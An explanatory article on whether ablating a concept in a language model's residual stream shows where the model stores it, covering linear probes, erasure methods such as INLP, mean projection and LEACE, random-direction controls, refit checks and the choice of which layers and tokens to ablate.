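# Does Ablating a Concept at One Token or Across Layers Show Where a Language Model Stores It?

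## What an ablation test does and what "stored" can mean

In an ablation test, researchers delete something inside a neural network while it runs and check whether its output changes. In large language models, they often delete a concept, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, to learn where the model stores it. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

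In a typical ablation test, a model with 32 layers receives the words "The kids near the fence". It should continue with "are", not "is", so it has to keep track of "kids" being plural. A researcher finds the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to plural, deletes it at the last word, "fence", after layer 15, and lets the model finish. The model still writes "are", so she concludes that it does not store grammatical number at layer 15.

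The conclusion does not follow from the result. To see why, we need to know how such a model moves information from word to word and what "store" could mean.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Say that the example has five, one per word. The model keeps a separate vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position, and every layer updates all five vectors. The running vector at a position is its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out that sum, which for a single position comes to

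$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of layer $k$'s attention and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network).

The MLP processes each position separately, so its output at "kids" has no effect on "fence" within that step. Only attention carries information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the residual stream at another. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position.

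Attention therefore has to bring the plural, or something computed from it, from "kids" to "fence" before the final layer. Attention copies information, so "kids" keeps what it had. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information that a layer adds to the stream stays there unless another layer deletes it. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar layout for facts. Activations carrying a fact's subject and relation were almost entirely on the subject's and relation's own tokens, and those carrying the answer were at the last token.

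The researcher's result has several possible explanations. The information that "kids" is plural may not have reached "fence" by layer 15. It may have arrived earlier and already produced a preference for "are" that no longer depends on it. Or it may have been there until she deleted it, and attention in layer 16 then copied it from "kids" again.

### Concepts as directions, and the probes that find them

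Deleting a concept requires an assumption about how a vector represents it, usually that the concept corresponds to a direction. If a residual stream has 4,096 numbers, it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the hypothesis is that moving along one line in that space changes the concept's value and little else. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "The kids walk the dog" and a two-dimensional space. One axis encodes the verb, "walk" or "go", and the other encodes grammatical number. After the number coordinate is set to zero, the model can still tell "walk" from "go" but no longer favors "walk" over "walks". Some concepts need several directions, which together make up a subspace. Others do not correspond to directions at all, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some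 settings.

Researchers commonly find the direction with a linear probe. They run many sentences through the model, record the vector at one chosen place, label each vector with the concept's value (singular or plural), and train a simple classifier to predict the label. If the classifier predicts well on new sentences, the concept can be read at that place, and the classifier's weights give a direction. Researchers can also get a direction by averaging the vectors for each value and taking the difference. As the model runs, ablation then subtracts the part of the vector that lies along that direction.

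### The grid of sites

A prompt of $T$ tokens in a model of $L$ layers produces a $T \times L$ grid of residual-stream vectors. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) lays out its measurements on this grid, which is the easiest way to compare ablation experiments. A site is one cell of the grid, at one layer and one token position. The example has 5 × 32 = 160 sites, and the researcher edited one of them.

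"Ablating layer $k$" here means editing the residual stream just after layer $k$ has added its output. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses this convention for both probing and deleting, and warns that it is easy to get wrong. One common software option returns the last layer's vector after an extra normalising step, so a researcher may probe one quantity and edit another without getting an error message. Under this convention, ablating layer 15 at "fence" removes everything that layers 1 to 15 had put along the concept direction at that position. It doesn't change layer 15's weights, and layer 16 can still write the concept back.

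Ablation experiments differ widely in which subset of the grid they pick. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction after each of a model's 80 layers. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) studied a model trained on paths through a grid world. At one layer at a time, it blanked out the vectors of every direction word ("NORTH", "WEST") except the most recent. Other experiments ablate the first few layers or the last few. A null result from one of these ablations does not predict the result of another.

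### Four meanings of "stored here"

The word "stored" hides a second difficulty. Applied to a site, it can mean at least four things:

- Readable: a probe can recover the concept from the vector at this site.
- Used: later computation takes the concept from this site and the output depends on it.
- First computed: the concept appears in the residual stream at this layer and was not there before.
- In the weights: the parameters that produce the concept belong to this layer.

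The weakest sense of "stored" is that information can be read from a model's activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic model the full input already constrains all later activations, so a hidden state holds no information that was missing from the text. The form of the information changes from layer to layer, as does whether later computation uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example of a model not using information it has. On trials where a model had picked the wrong value for a variable, a probe on its final-layer residual stream still recovered the correct value 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

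Changing an activation can also change a model's answer in layers where a probe reads the concept poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count objects in simple images. The model has image patches instead of a language model's tokens, and it gives its answer from one extra position. They probed the patches for the count and also used activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one the model had on a different input. In the middle layers the probe did poorly, but replacing the activation at an object's patch could flip the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers a probe could read the count from the same patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the activation there did not change the answer. They tentatively suggest that attention carries the count from the patches to the answer position in the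 middle layers and has stopped doing so by the end. A researcher using only the probe would have looked in the wrong layers. Jiang reports a similar gap in pretrained language models, where the concept was most readable several layers above the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

Ablating activations can test whether a concept is "stored" at a site in the sense that the model uses it from there. If deleting the concept at a site changes the output, and deleting something else of the same size there does not, then later computation was probably using the concept from that site. A null result is evidence against such use, but only at that site. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports a null result in BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. A probe on BERT's final layer could tell with 85% accuracy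 whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%, very slightly higher than before. No attention follows the final layer, so the model could not have recovered the property from another position, and the result is fairly strong evidence that word prediction does not use phrase boundaries from that layer. BERT may still use them elsewhere, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that it processes them earlier. When they hid the word to be predicted and deleted the property layer by layer, the deletions at layers 5 and 7 hurt prediction most, though the loss was small.

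Ablation is much weaker evidence of where the model first computes a concept. Since the residual stream carries information forward, a deletion after layer 15 also removes what layer 4 wrote. If performance drops, the concept could have originated in either layer. There may be no single layer of origin. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) treats concept formation as happening over a range of layers, and regards a direction taken at one depth as marking only where the concept is easiest to separate.

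*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) distinguishes work that localises behaviour in a model's parameters from work that localises it in activations. Deleting a direction from the residual stream is the second kind, since it leaves every parameter in place. Hase and colleagues tested whether activation results show which weights to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, predicts correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject of the sentence, restored the original activations a few layers at a time, and recorded where this brought back the right answer. Then they rewrote the fact by editing the weights of a single layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the activation results raised that to 94.8%. They also found that activation results added little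 when they located facts by zeroing activations, which is closer to ablation.

Even the question of which weights store a fact may not have a single answer. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that a model needs for one fact in one type of question. Switching off such a component is equivalent to zeroing its parameters, so this method tests the role of the weights. In one model tested on countries' official languages, switching off a set cut accuracy on its own fact and question type by between 29% and 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other question types and on other facts in the same question type. The model therefore uses partly different weights to answer "What is the official language of Brazil?" and the multiple-choice version of that question.

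### What a fair test would need

The researcher's restated claim is that the model does not use grammatical number from the last token after layer 15. Her null result supports even this claim only if three conditions hold.

The ablation must actually remove the concept at the site. Deleting a probe's direction often fails to do this, because the same information lies along other directions too. Jiang trained one small transformer to track how deeply brackets are nested. After the probe's direction was deleted, a new probe read the depth perfectly, as the old one had before. The result can also depend on how many directions are deleted. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. In one of them, all 42 test answers stayed correct when a single concept direction was deleted in the second pass, but only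 6 did when ten directions were deleted there. Those ten were the directions that best reconstructed the whole vector, so deleting them removed more than one concept, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from losing the concept itself.

A wide ablation can remove more than its target. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the standard that a removal should erase the target completely and leave everything else intact, but these two goals conflict. To erase fine-grained parts of speech from BERT, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 585 directions. Word accuracy fell from 94% to 12%, but deleting 585 random directions also lowered it to 56%. Guerner and colleagues show that complete removal can be the wrong goal. In their toy vocabulary, "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, so the choice of verb reveals the number, and removing all information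 about number would also remove the information about which verb was used.

The researcher must also block, or at least measure, the other routes by which the concept could reach the output. In her case the obvious one runs from "kids" to "fence" through any of layers 16 to 32. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports spare routes of this kind in a model that takes images as well as text and writes its answers as a list of letters separated by commas. Each comma has to collect information from the answer before it. When the comma's attention to that answer was blocked, the model wrote the same letter again in 68% of cases. But the comma can collect this information in either of two separate ranges of layers, so blocking only one range would make the connection look unimportant.

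*From Behavior to Mechanism* ablated the direction at all 80 layers because later layers can rewrite what is deleted at a single layer. In one half of the data, this reduced derailed replies, the behaviour under study, from 21 of 50 to 9, compared with 19 when a random direction was ablated. That is good evidence that the model uses the direction somewhere, but it doesn't show which of the 80 layers matter. Every choice of sites involves this trade-off, since ablating at more sites leaves the model fewer ways to restore what was deleted but gives less information about location.

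A token can also matter because of how it affects attention, even when it does not hold the concept. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found that the words around a name help a model copy the name later. But when the position doing the copying could attend only to those words, they generally did not carry the name. They guide later positions in extracting it from the name's own tokens. Damage from blanking out a whole token is therefore weaker evidence that the token holds a concept than damage from deleting only the concept there.

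Finally, the behaviour being tested has to depend on the concept. Choosing between "are" and "is" after "The kids near the fence" does require number. If the researcher instead checked whether the model could continue with "laughed", which fits both singular and plural subjects, deleting number might make no difference at any site. This is harder to judge in advance for less clear-cut concepts, since models also encode properties that their task does not require, as Elazar and colleagues note from earlier work. A useful check is to look for a set of sites where the same deletion does change the output. Without one, a null result at layer 15 may reflect the choice of task rather than anything about layer 15.

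## Erasing the concept and checking that it is gone

The researcher in the example can learn something from ablating "plural" at "fence" only if the ablation really removes it. The simplest method deletes a single direction. Let $h$ be the residual stream at the site and $w$ a vector of length 1 along the concept direction. The dot product $h \cdot w$ measures how far $h$ extends along $w$, and the ablation subtracts that part:

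$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

For example, if $h = (5, 0)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h \cdot w = 3$ and $h' = (3.2, -2.4)$. The dot product of $h'$ and $w$ is 0. Since this holds for every input, a probe with weights $w$ now gives the same output for singular and plural sentences. But the edit removes only the component along $w$, so a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions keeps the other 4,095, and the concept may still be encoded in those.

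### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Jiang gives a two-number example. Let $y$ be +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and suppose the model writes it twice, so that $h = (y, y)$. A probe can read $y$ perfectly from the first number alone, using the direction $w = (1, 0)$. Deleting that direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on $h'$ reads $y$ perfectly from the second number.

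The effect on the model's output depends on which copy of the concept the later layers use. If they use the erased copy, the model starts making mistakes. If they use the intact copy, the output doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not use the concept from this site. In both cases a copy of the concept remains, so she has not tested whether the model can do without it.

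Training a new probe on the ablated activations exposes the problem. Jiang ran this refit check on small networks with four layers and 128 numbers per position. Some were transformers, and others were recurrent networks or Mamba models, which update a running state instead of using attention. They learned three tasks:

- Dyck: track how deeply brackets are nested.
- Parity: track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
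- S3: track the combined effect of a series of reorderings of three objects.

Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 in the bracket-tracking transformer and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in Mamba's last layer on Parity. Across all tasks, networks and training runs, 58 of 60 refitted probes scored within 0.02 of the original. A probe for a concept with many values has several weight directions, and deleting all of them at once did not erase the concept either.

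Both cases from the two-number example appeared in the results. On Dyck, deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by close to a third, although the refitted probe lost no accuracy. On Parity and S3, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Erasing more directions showed that these models do use the information the probe detects, although the small drop seems to suggest otherwise.

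A probe's direction can also be a poor target because the activations hardly vary along it. Before training a probe, researchers often rescale every coordinate to have the same spread. To use the probe on the original activations, they then divide each weight by that coordinate's spread, which inflates the weights of coordinates that barely change. In a pretrained Mamba on Parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. Jiang therefore disregards single-direction results unless the activations have at least three times as much variation along the direction as along a random one.

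### Repeating the deletion: INLP

If a new probe can find the concept again, the obvious response is to delete the new probe's direction too. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into an algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weights give zero. This deletes every direction that it used.
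3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and delete its directions as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

In the two-number example, the first round deletes one copy of $y$, the second round deletes the other, and a third classifier cannot predict $y$. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each classifier's directions are at right angles to all the earlier ones, so a researcher can combine the rounds into one projection and apply it while the model runs.

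INLP is designed to stop every linear classifier from detecting a concept, but it doesn't protect against nonlinear ones. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to a set of word vectors to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance, but a small nonlinear network trained on the altered vectors still reached 85.0%. The layers after an ablation site are also nonlinear, so they could in principle use what INLP leaves behind.

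The other problem is that INLP deletes many directions, and each one carries other information besides the concept. Elazar and colleagues therefore introduced the matched random control, which deletes the same number of random directions at the same site. If the random deletion does as much damage, the result is not evidence that the model uses the concept.

Jiang ran INLP inside the small networks with this control, removing at most 100 directions. In the table, a drop of 0 means the model kept its full accuracy, and a drop of 1 means its accuracy fell to chance. All figures are averages over four training runs.

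| Task and model | Probe accuracy left (chance) | Drop, 32 INLP directions | Drop, 32 random | Drop, full INLP run | Drop, as many random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, transformer | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Dyck, Mamba | 0.45 (0.09) | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Parity, transformer | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
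| S3, transformer | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| S3, Mamba | 0.22 (0.17) | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

On Parity and S3, the full run reversed the single-direction result. In nine of the ten combinations of task and network, including recurrent networks not shown here, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98, while random deletions of the same size caused drops of at most 0.04. The exception was Mamba on Parity, where the four runs differed widely and one showed no drop.

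The Dyck results are harder to interpret. INLP reached its limit of 100 directions without bringing the probe to chance, and deleting 100 of 128 dimensions is destructive even when they are chosen at random. Jiang therefore compares the Dyck models at 32 directions, where random deletion does little harm to the transformer and to Mamba. The comparison is weaker for the recurrent networks, because deleting 32 random directions already lowers one network's performance by 0.28.

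Complete erasure is harder in wider models. Jiang also tested two pretrained models after fine-tuning them on the tasks: Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M. Both have 768 numbers per position, and Jiang raised the limit to 256 directions. On Parity, the deletion lowered Pythia's score by 0.71 and Mamba's by 0.89, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random directions. Only 4 of the 16 erasures reached chance before hitting the limit, so the measured drops are lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. A result of no drop would have been nearly worthless, because the concept was still readable in most runs. Today's large models have thousands of numbers per position, so researchers using INLP on them should expect the same difficulty.

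### Using class means: mean projection and LEACE

INLP deletes so many directions partly because each classifier finds only one of many ways to read the concept. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed a more direct choice, mean projection, which deletes the direction between the average activations for the two values:

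$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{plural}} - \mu_{\text{singular}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{plural}} - \mu_{\text{singular}} \rVert}$$

In the two-number example, the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The direction between them includes both copies of $y$, so projecting it out once turns every $h$ into (0, 0). For a concept with more than two values, researchers typically delete one direction per value, from the average of all other activations to the average for that value. On the word vectors that Ravfogel and colleagues used, one step of mean projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

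*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every value of the concept has the same average activation. Intuitively, a linear classifier's average score for plural sentences equals its score at the average plural activation, so if the singular average is the same, both groups get the same average score. Variation around that score cannot help, because the usual training losses are convex, and variation can only add to the expected loss. Mean projection makes the two averages equal, so it meets this condition exactly on the data used to compute them.

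The method still has weaknesses. A few extreme activations can shift an average and change the direction. If the plural sentences in the training data are also longer, part of the direction will encode length. Deleting the direction also removes any unrelated information encoded along it.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a vector of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2 = x_1 + z$. The concept $z$ and the number $x_1$ are each +1 or −1, and they are independent. The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which differ only in $x_2$, so mean projection sets $x_2$ to zero. This removes both $z$ and the copy of $x_1$ in $x_2$. A better edit replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$, which removes only $z$. After either edit, a linear classifier can no longer detect $z$, but the average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for the better edit.

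Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), finds the better edit in general:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The formula first subtracts the average activation $\mathbb{E}[X]$. The matrix $W$ then rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the concept's labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The result is the part of the activation that a linear classifier could use to predict the concept, and LEACE subtracts it from the original activation. Among edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, that prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept.

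Subtracting the average first also avoids using zero as an arbitrary reference point. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special meaning in a model, so setting a component's output to zero may push the model into an unusual state. Replacing the output with its average is a popular alternative. The same concern applies when erasing a single direction. Suppose activations measure 11 along $w$ for plural sentences and 9 for singular ones. Plain projection moves all of them by about 10 to remove a difference of 2. LEACE moves the two groups towards 10 instead, so the average activation doesn't change.

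LEACE can still do harm because its projection is not at right angles to the deleted direction, so it can make vectors longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing, the vectors in some models grew without limit until the researchers added a correction. Like INLP, LEACE removes only linear information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without wrecking the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

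### How the choice of eraser changes the result

The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from BERT, one layer at a time, and measured how well it still predicted words. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little damage up to layer 8 and the most at layer 11.

Much of INLP's peak at layer 6 could be general damage, so INLP alone is weak evidence that the concept sits in the middle of the network. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still beat the majority guess afterwards. The random control deleted only 18 directions, so it is a fair comparison for LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions, but not for INLP. LEACE's peak at layer 11 is better evidence that the model uses parts of speech from there. It doesn't prove that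 the concept matters less earlier on, because BERT has hardly any layers left after layer 11 in which to restore it.

The estimated size of an effect also depends on the erasure method. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used all three methods to repeat part of Elazar and colleagues' BERT study. They erased each word's grammatical role (such as subject or object) and its part of speech, both fine-grained and coarse. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94% before any erasure.

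| Accuracy after deleting | Grammatical role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP directions | 9% | 15% | 73% |
| As many random directions | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Mean projection directions | 79% | 65% | 87% |
| As many random directions | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| LEACE directions | 87% | 71% | 90% |
| As many random directions | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Two of the three INLP results are uninterpretable because deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the concept. INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical role and 765 for fine parts of speech. Mean projection and LEACE needed to remove only 41 and 45 for the same properties, and random deletions of that size had almost no effect. The losses from these two methods are much smaller than those from INLP, but they are far more convincing evidence that BERT uses these properties.

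Elazar and colleagues found that random deletion did much less damage than INLP for fine parts of speech, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not replicate this control result. They attribute the difference to random factors in INLP's training, which needed more rounds in their replication. They report a single run of each experiment, but say that repeated runs gave similar results.

Elazar and colleagues also proposed a check for collateral damage. Researchers give the correct label back to the model as an extra input, retrain the final prediction step and see whether accuracy recovers. If it does, losing the label is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE for all three properties. After INLP it returned to only 87% for grammatical role and 92% for fine parts of speech. The check may miss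 some collateral damage, since retraining may also repair damage unrelated to the label.

### Testing whether the concept is gone

A direction that classifies a concept well may not be the right one to delete. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 study of Llama-2-7b-chat, compared several ways to find a direction for pleasantness, using pairs of everyday scenarios in which one is more pleasant than the other. For example, forgetting to wear a mask at a pet store is better than forgetting it at a nursing home. Logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, classified best, with about 83% accuracy. But deleting its direction did not make a new classifier any less accurate. Deleting the difference of class means or applying LEACE removed much more of the information about pleasantness.

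The study suggests that logistic regression relied on accidental features of the dataset, which would also explain why adding its direction to later layers influenced the model's text less than adding the other directions did. Alternatively, as in the two-number example, the probe may have found one valid way to read the concept and left the others untouched. In either case, the probe's accuracy did not reveal the problem.

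The same study shows why the new classifier should be trained on different data from the eraser. The classifier scored 50%, exactly chance, when trained on the examples used to fit LEACE or the class means, but it scored higher when trained on other examples from the same dataset. The eraser had partly overfit its training examples, so the proven guarantee did not fully carry over to new ones.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, found a larger gap with less data. They studied traits such as sycophancy and humour in three Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, and split 200 examples per trait into 120 for the eraser, 40 for training a new probe and 40 for testing it. LEACE lowered the average probe accuracy from 0.893 to 0.663, and INLP with 20 directions lowered it to 0.669. Deleting the same number of random directions as each method left it at 0.893 and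 0.891, respectively. Neither method brought accuracy near 0.5, probably because 120 examples are too few to estimate the averages precisely in a space of 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions.

Razdan and Balamurugan also tested a filter that shrinks certain directions without deleting them, and a new probe's accuracy stayed at 0.893. A linear probe can undo such shrinking by using larger weights, so weakening a concept does not erase it, though it may well change the model's behaviour.

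The refit check tests whether the concept is still there. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, instead test how an edit affects the predictions of probes they trained on unedited activations and separate data. They score each edit from 0 to 1 on completeness and selectivity. Completeness is 1 if the probe no longer favours any value of the concept. For a concept with two values, it is 0 if the probe is still certain of one. Selectivity is 1 if the probe's predictions about another property stay the same.

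Their test case was close to the researcher's. BERT had to fill in the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ... the door". The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and the other property was whether the nearer noun ("keys") was singular or plural. In the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 on completeness and 0.78 on selectivity. For a concept with two values, a completeness of 0.33 corresponds to a probe that still gives one of them a probability of about 83%. A second erasure method, RLACE, scored 0.30 and 0.78. A method that uses INLP's own classifiers to push the activation towards the opposite grammatical number scored 1.00 and 0.72.

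These low scores may partly reflect the probes used to measure them. Canby and colleagues point out that English has no sentence in which "boy" is neither singular nor plural, so their probes were never trained on an activation without number and may respond to one unpredictably. A refitted probe avoids this problem because it trains on the ablated activations. But unlike the model's later layers, it can adapt to the edit, so its success shows that information remains at the site but not that the model can still use it. Refitting is the safer check for a null result because a new probe can find information that the original probe misses.

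*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports a null result that passes these tests. The paper examines whether models that match images with text in many languages do worse on some languages because of how they encode which language a text is in. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the language from at least 99% to chance. Accuracy at finding the right text for an image changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, no more than after deleting the same number of random directions. This is good evidence that the linear encoding of language does not cause the weaker performance. A test with a nonlinear eraser was inconclusive, so a nonlinear encoding could still be a cause.

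### A procedure for one site

For "plural" at "fence" after layer 15, the researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Fit the eraser. She splits her labelled sentences into three parts and uses the first to fit mean projection or LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection, which is simpler and faster, and adding LEACE if the controls look suspicious. The first part should be large, given how much a small one cost Razdan and Balamurugan.
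2. Ablate. She applies the eraser at the site while the model runs, and records both the ablated activations and the model's choice between "are" and "is".
3. Refit a probe. She trains a new probe on ablated activations from the second part and tests it on the third. If it beats chance, an unchanged output is no evidence that the model does without the concept at this site.
4. Run the matched random control. She deletes the same number of random directions at the same site, repeats this with many random draws, and compares the damage. If the random deletions are themselves destructive, she needs an eraser that removes fewer directions.
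5. Confirm that the probe and the edit act on the same tensor, meaning the same array of numbers in the running model. In Jiang's experiments, a Mamba layer returned its own output and the earlier residual stream separately, and only their sum was the stream after that layer. Saving the earlier stream alone gave a vector that differed from the right one by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. A simple test is to ablate, read the activation back through the code that feeds the probe, and check that its value along each deleted direction is now the same for every sentence.

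## Choosing the layers: one, the first n, the last n or all

The researcher can now erase "plural" at one site and check that it is gone. But she picked layer 15 arbitrarily, and she could also have ablated after several layers in the same run. In a model with $L$ layers, researchers use four variants:

- Single-layer ablation edits the residual stream after one layer, $k$. It deletes whatever layers 1 to $k$ have put along the concept direction at that token. Layers $k+1$ to $L$ can write the concept back.
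- First-n ablation edits the stream after each of layers 1 to $n$. Within that range, no layer can build on what an earlier one wrote, but layers $n+1$ to $L$ can still write the concept back.
- Last-n ablation edits the stream after each of the final $n$ layers. The earlier layers run normally, and no layer runs after the last deletion.
- All-layer ablation edits the stream after every layer.

Whether the plural is ablated at "fence" after layer 15 alone or after each of layers 1 to 15, it is gone from "fence" after layer 15, and the 17 remaining layers can copy it again from "kids". But if layer 10 uses the plural at "fence" to start favouring "are", only ablating after each of layers 1 to 15 prevents this, because ablating after layer 15 alone happens after layer 10 has already run.

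At the last token, last-n ablation always edits the vector from which the model predicts the next word, so it deletes the plural just before the prediction, whichever layer or token it came from. If the model then stops favouring "are", the result doesn't show whether the plural arrived at layer 3 or at layer 31.

### A model with four layers

We can calculate these differences exactly in a toy model with four layers and two tokens. The source token S carries the concept at strength 1 from the start, as "kids" carries the plural. The final token F starts at 0, like "fence". Each layer takes the previous layer's strengths as input, and an ablation sets the strength at one token to 0. The output is F's strength after layer 4, which is 1 without ablation.

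In Case A, layer 3 copies the whole concept from S to F.

| Layers ablated | Output, ablating F | Output, ablating S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| 3 only | 0 | 1 |
| 4 only | 0 | 1 |
| First 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Last 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Last 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the concept at F after layer 1 or 2 has no effect, because the concept is not there yet and layer 3 still copies it from S. Ablating it at F after layer 3 or 4 deletes the copy. Ablating it at S after layer 1 or 2 leaves layer 3 with nothing to copy, but ablating it there after layer 3 or 4 has no effect, because F already has the copy.

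Ablating only F would lead a researcher to report that the model uses the concept late, and ablating only S that it uses the concept early, although both results reflect the same copying step. A researcher needs both columns to see that the concept moves in layer 3.

In Case B, layers 2 and 4 each copy half of the concept from S to F.

| Layers ablated | Output, ablating F | Output, ablating S |
|---|---|---|
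| 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| 2 only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 only | 0 | 1 |
| First 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Last 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Last 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All 4 | 0 | 0 |

Here, even ablating F after each of the first three layers leaves half the output, because layer 4 adds that half afterwards. If half the usual strength is enough for the model to choose "are", a researcher who records only the chosen word will see no effect from any ablation of F that stops before layer 4. She would see the loss if she recorded how much more probable "are" was than "is".

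The tables also show that the useful series of ablations are first-n at F, which leaves only what later layers write, and last-n at S, which leaves only what F has already received. At F, each deletion removes everything that arrived earlier, so only the last deletion matters and every last-n ablation gives the same result as ablating F after layer 4 alone. At S, no layer writes the concept again, so only the first deletion matters and every first-n ablation gives the same result as ablating S after layer 1.

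In real models, unlike this one, the output need not be the concept itself. Suppose layer 2 copies the plural to "fence", and layer 3 turns it into a preference for "are" along a different direction. Deleting the plural after each of the final two layers then has no effect, because layer 3 has already used it. Only an ablation that reaches back to layer 2 changes the answer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gives an idea of how much this can matter in Huginn, a model that runs the same four layers 16 times. Deleting the direction for the concept a question was about left 61% of previously correct answers intact, while deleting the direction for the answer word left none. A null result from a last-n ablation may therefore mean that the model had already converted the concept into an answer.

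### Early and late cuts in trained models

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of partial cut on the same model. They studied "cramming", in which an optimiser adjusts a single artificial input vector until a language model can reproduce a whole passage from it. The vector works but harms the model in other ways. Placing it before the original text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short description from 62% to about 40%.

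To find the layers responsible, they blocked attention to the artificial vector at one layer at a time, then from the first layer up to layer $k$, and then from layer $k$ to the last. Blocking only the first several of the 32 layers brought accuracy back to normal. When they blocked from layer $k$ to the last, accuracy stayed near its reduced level until the block included early layers. Two smaller models gave consistent results.

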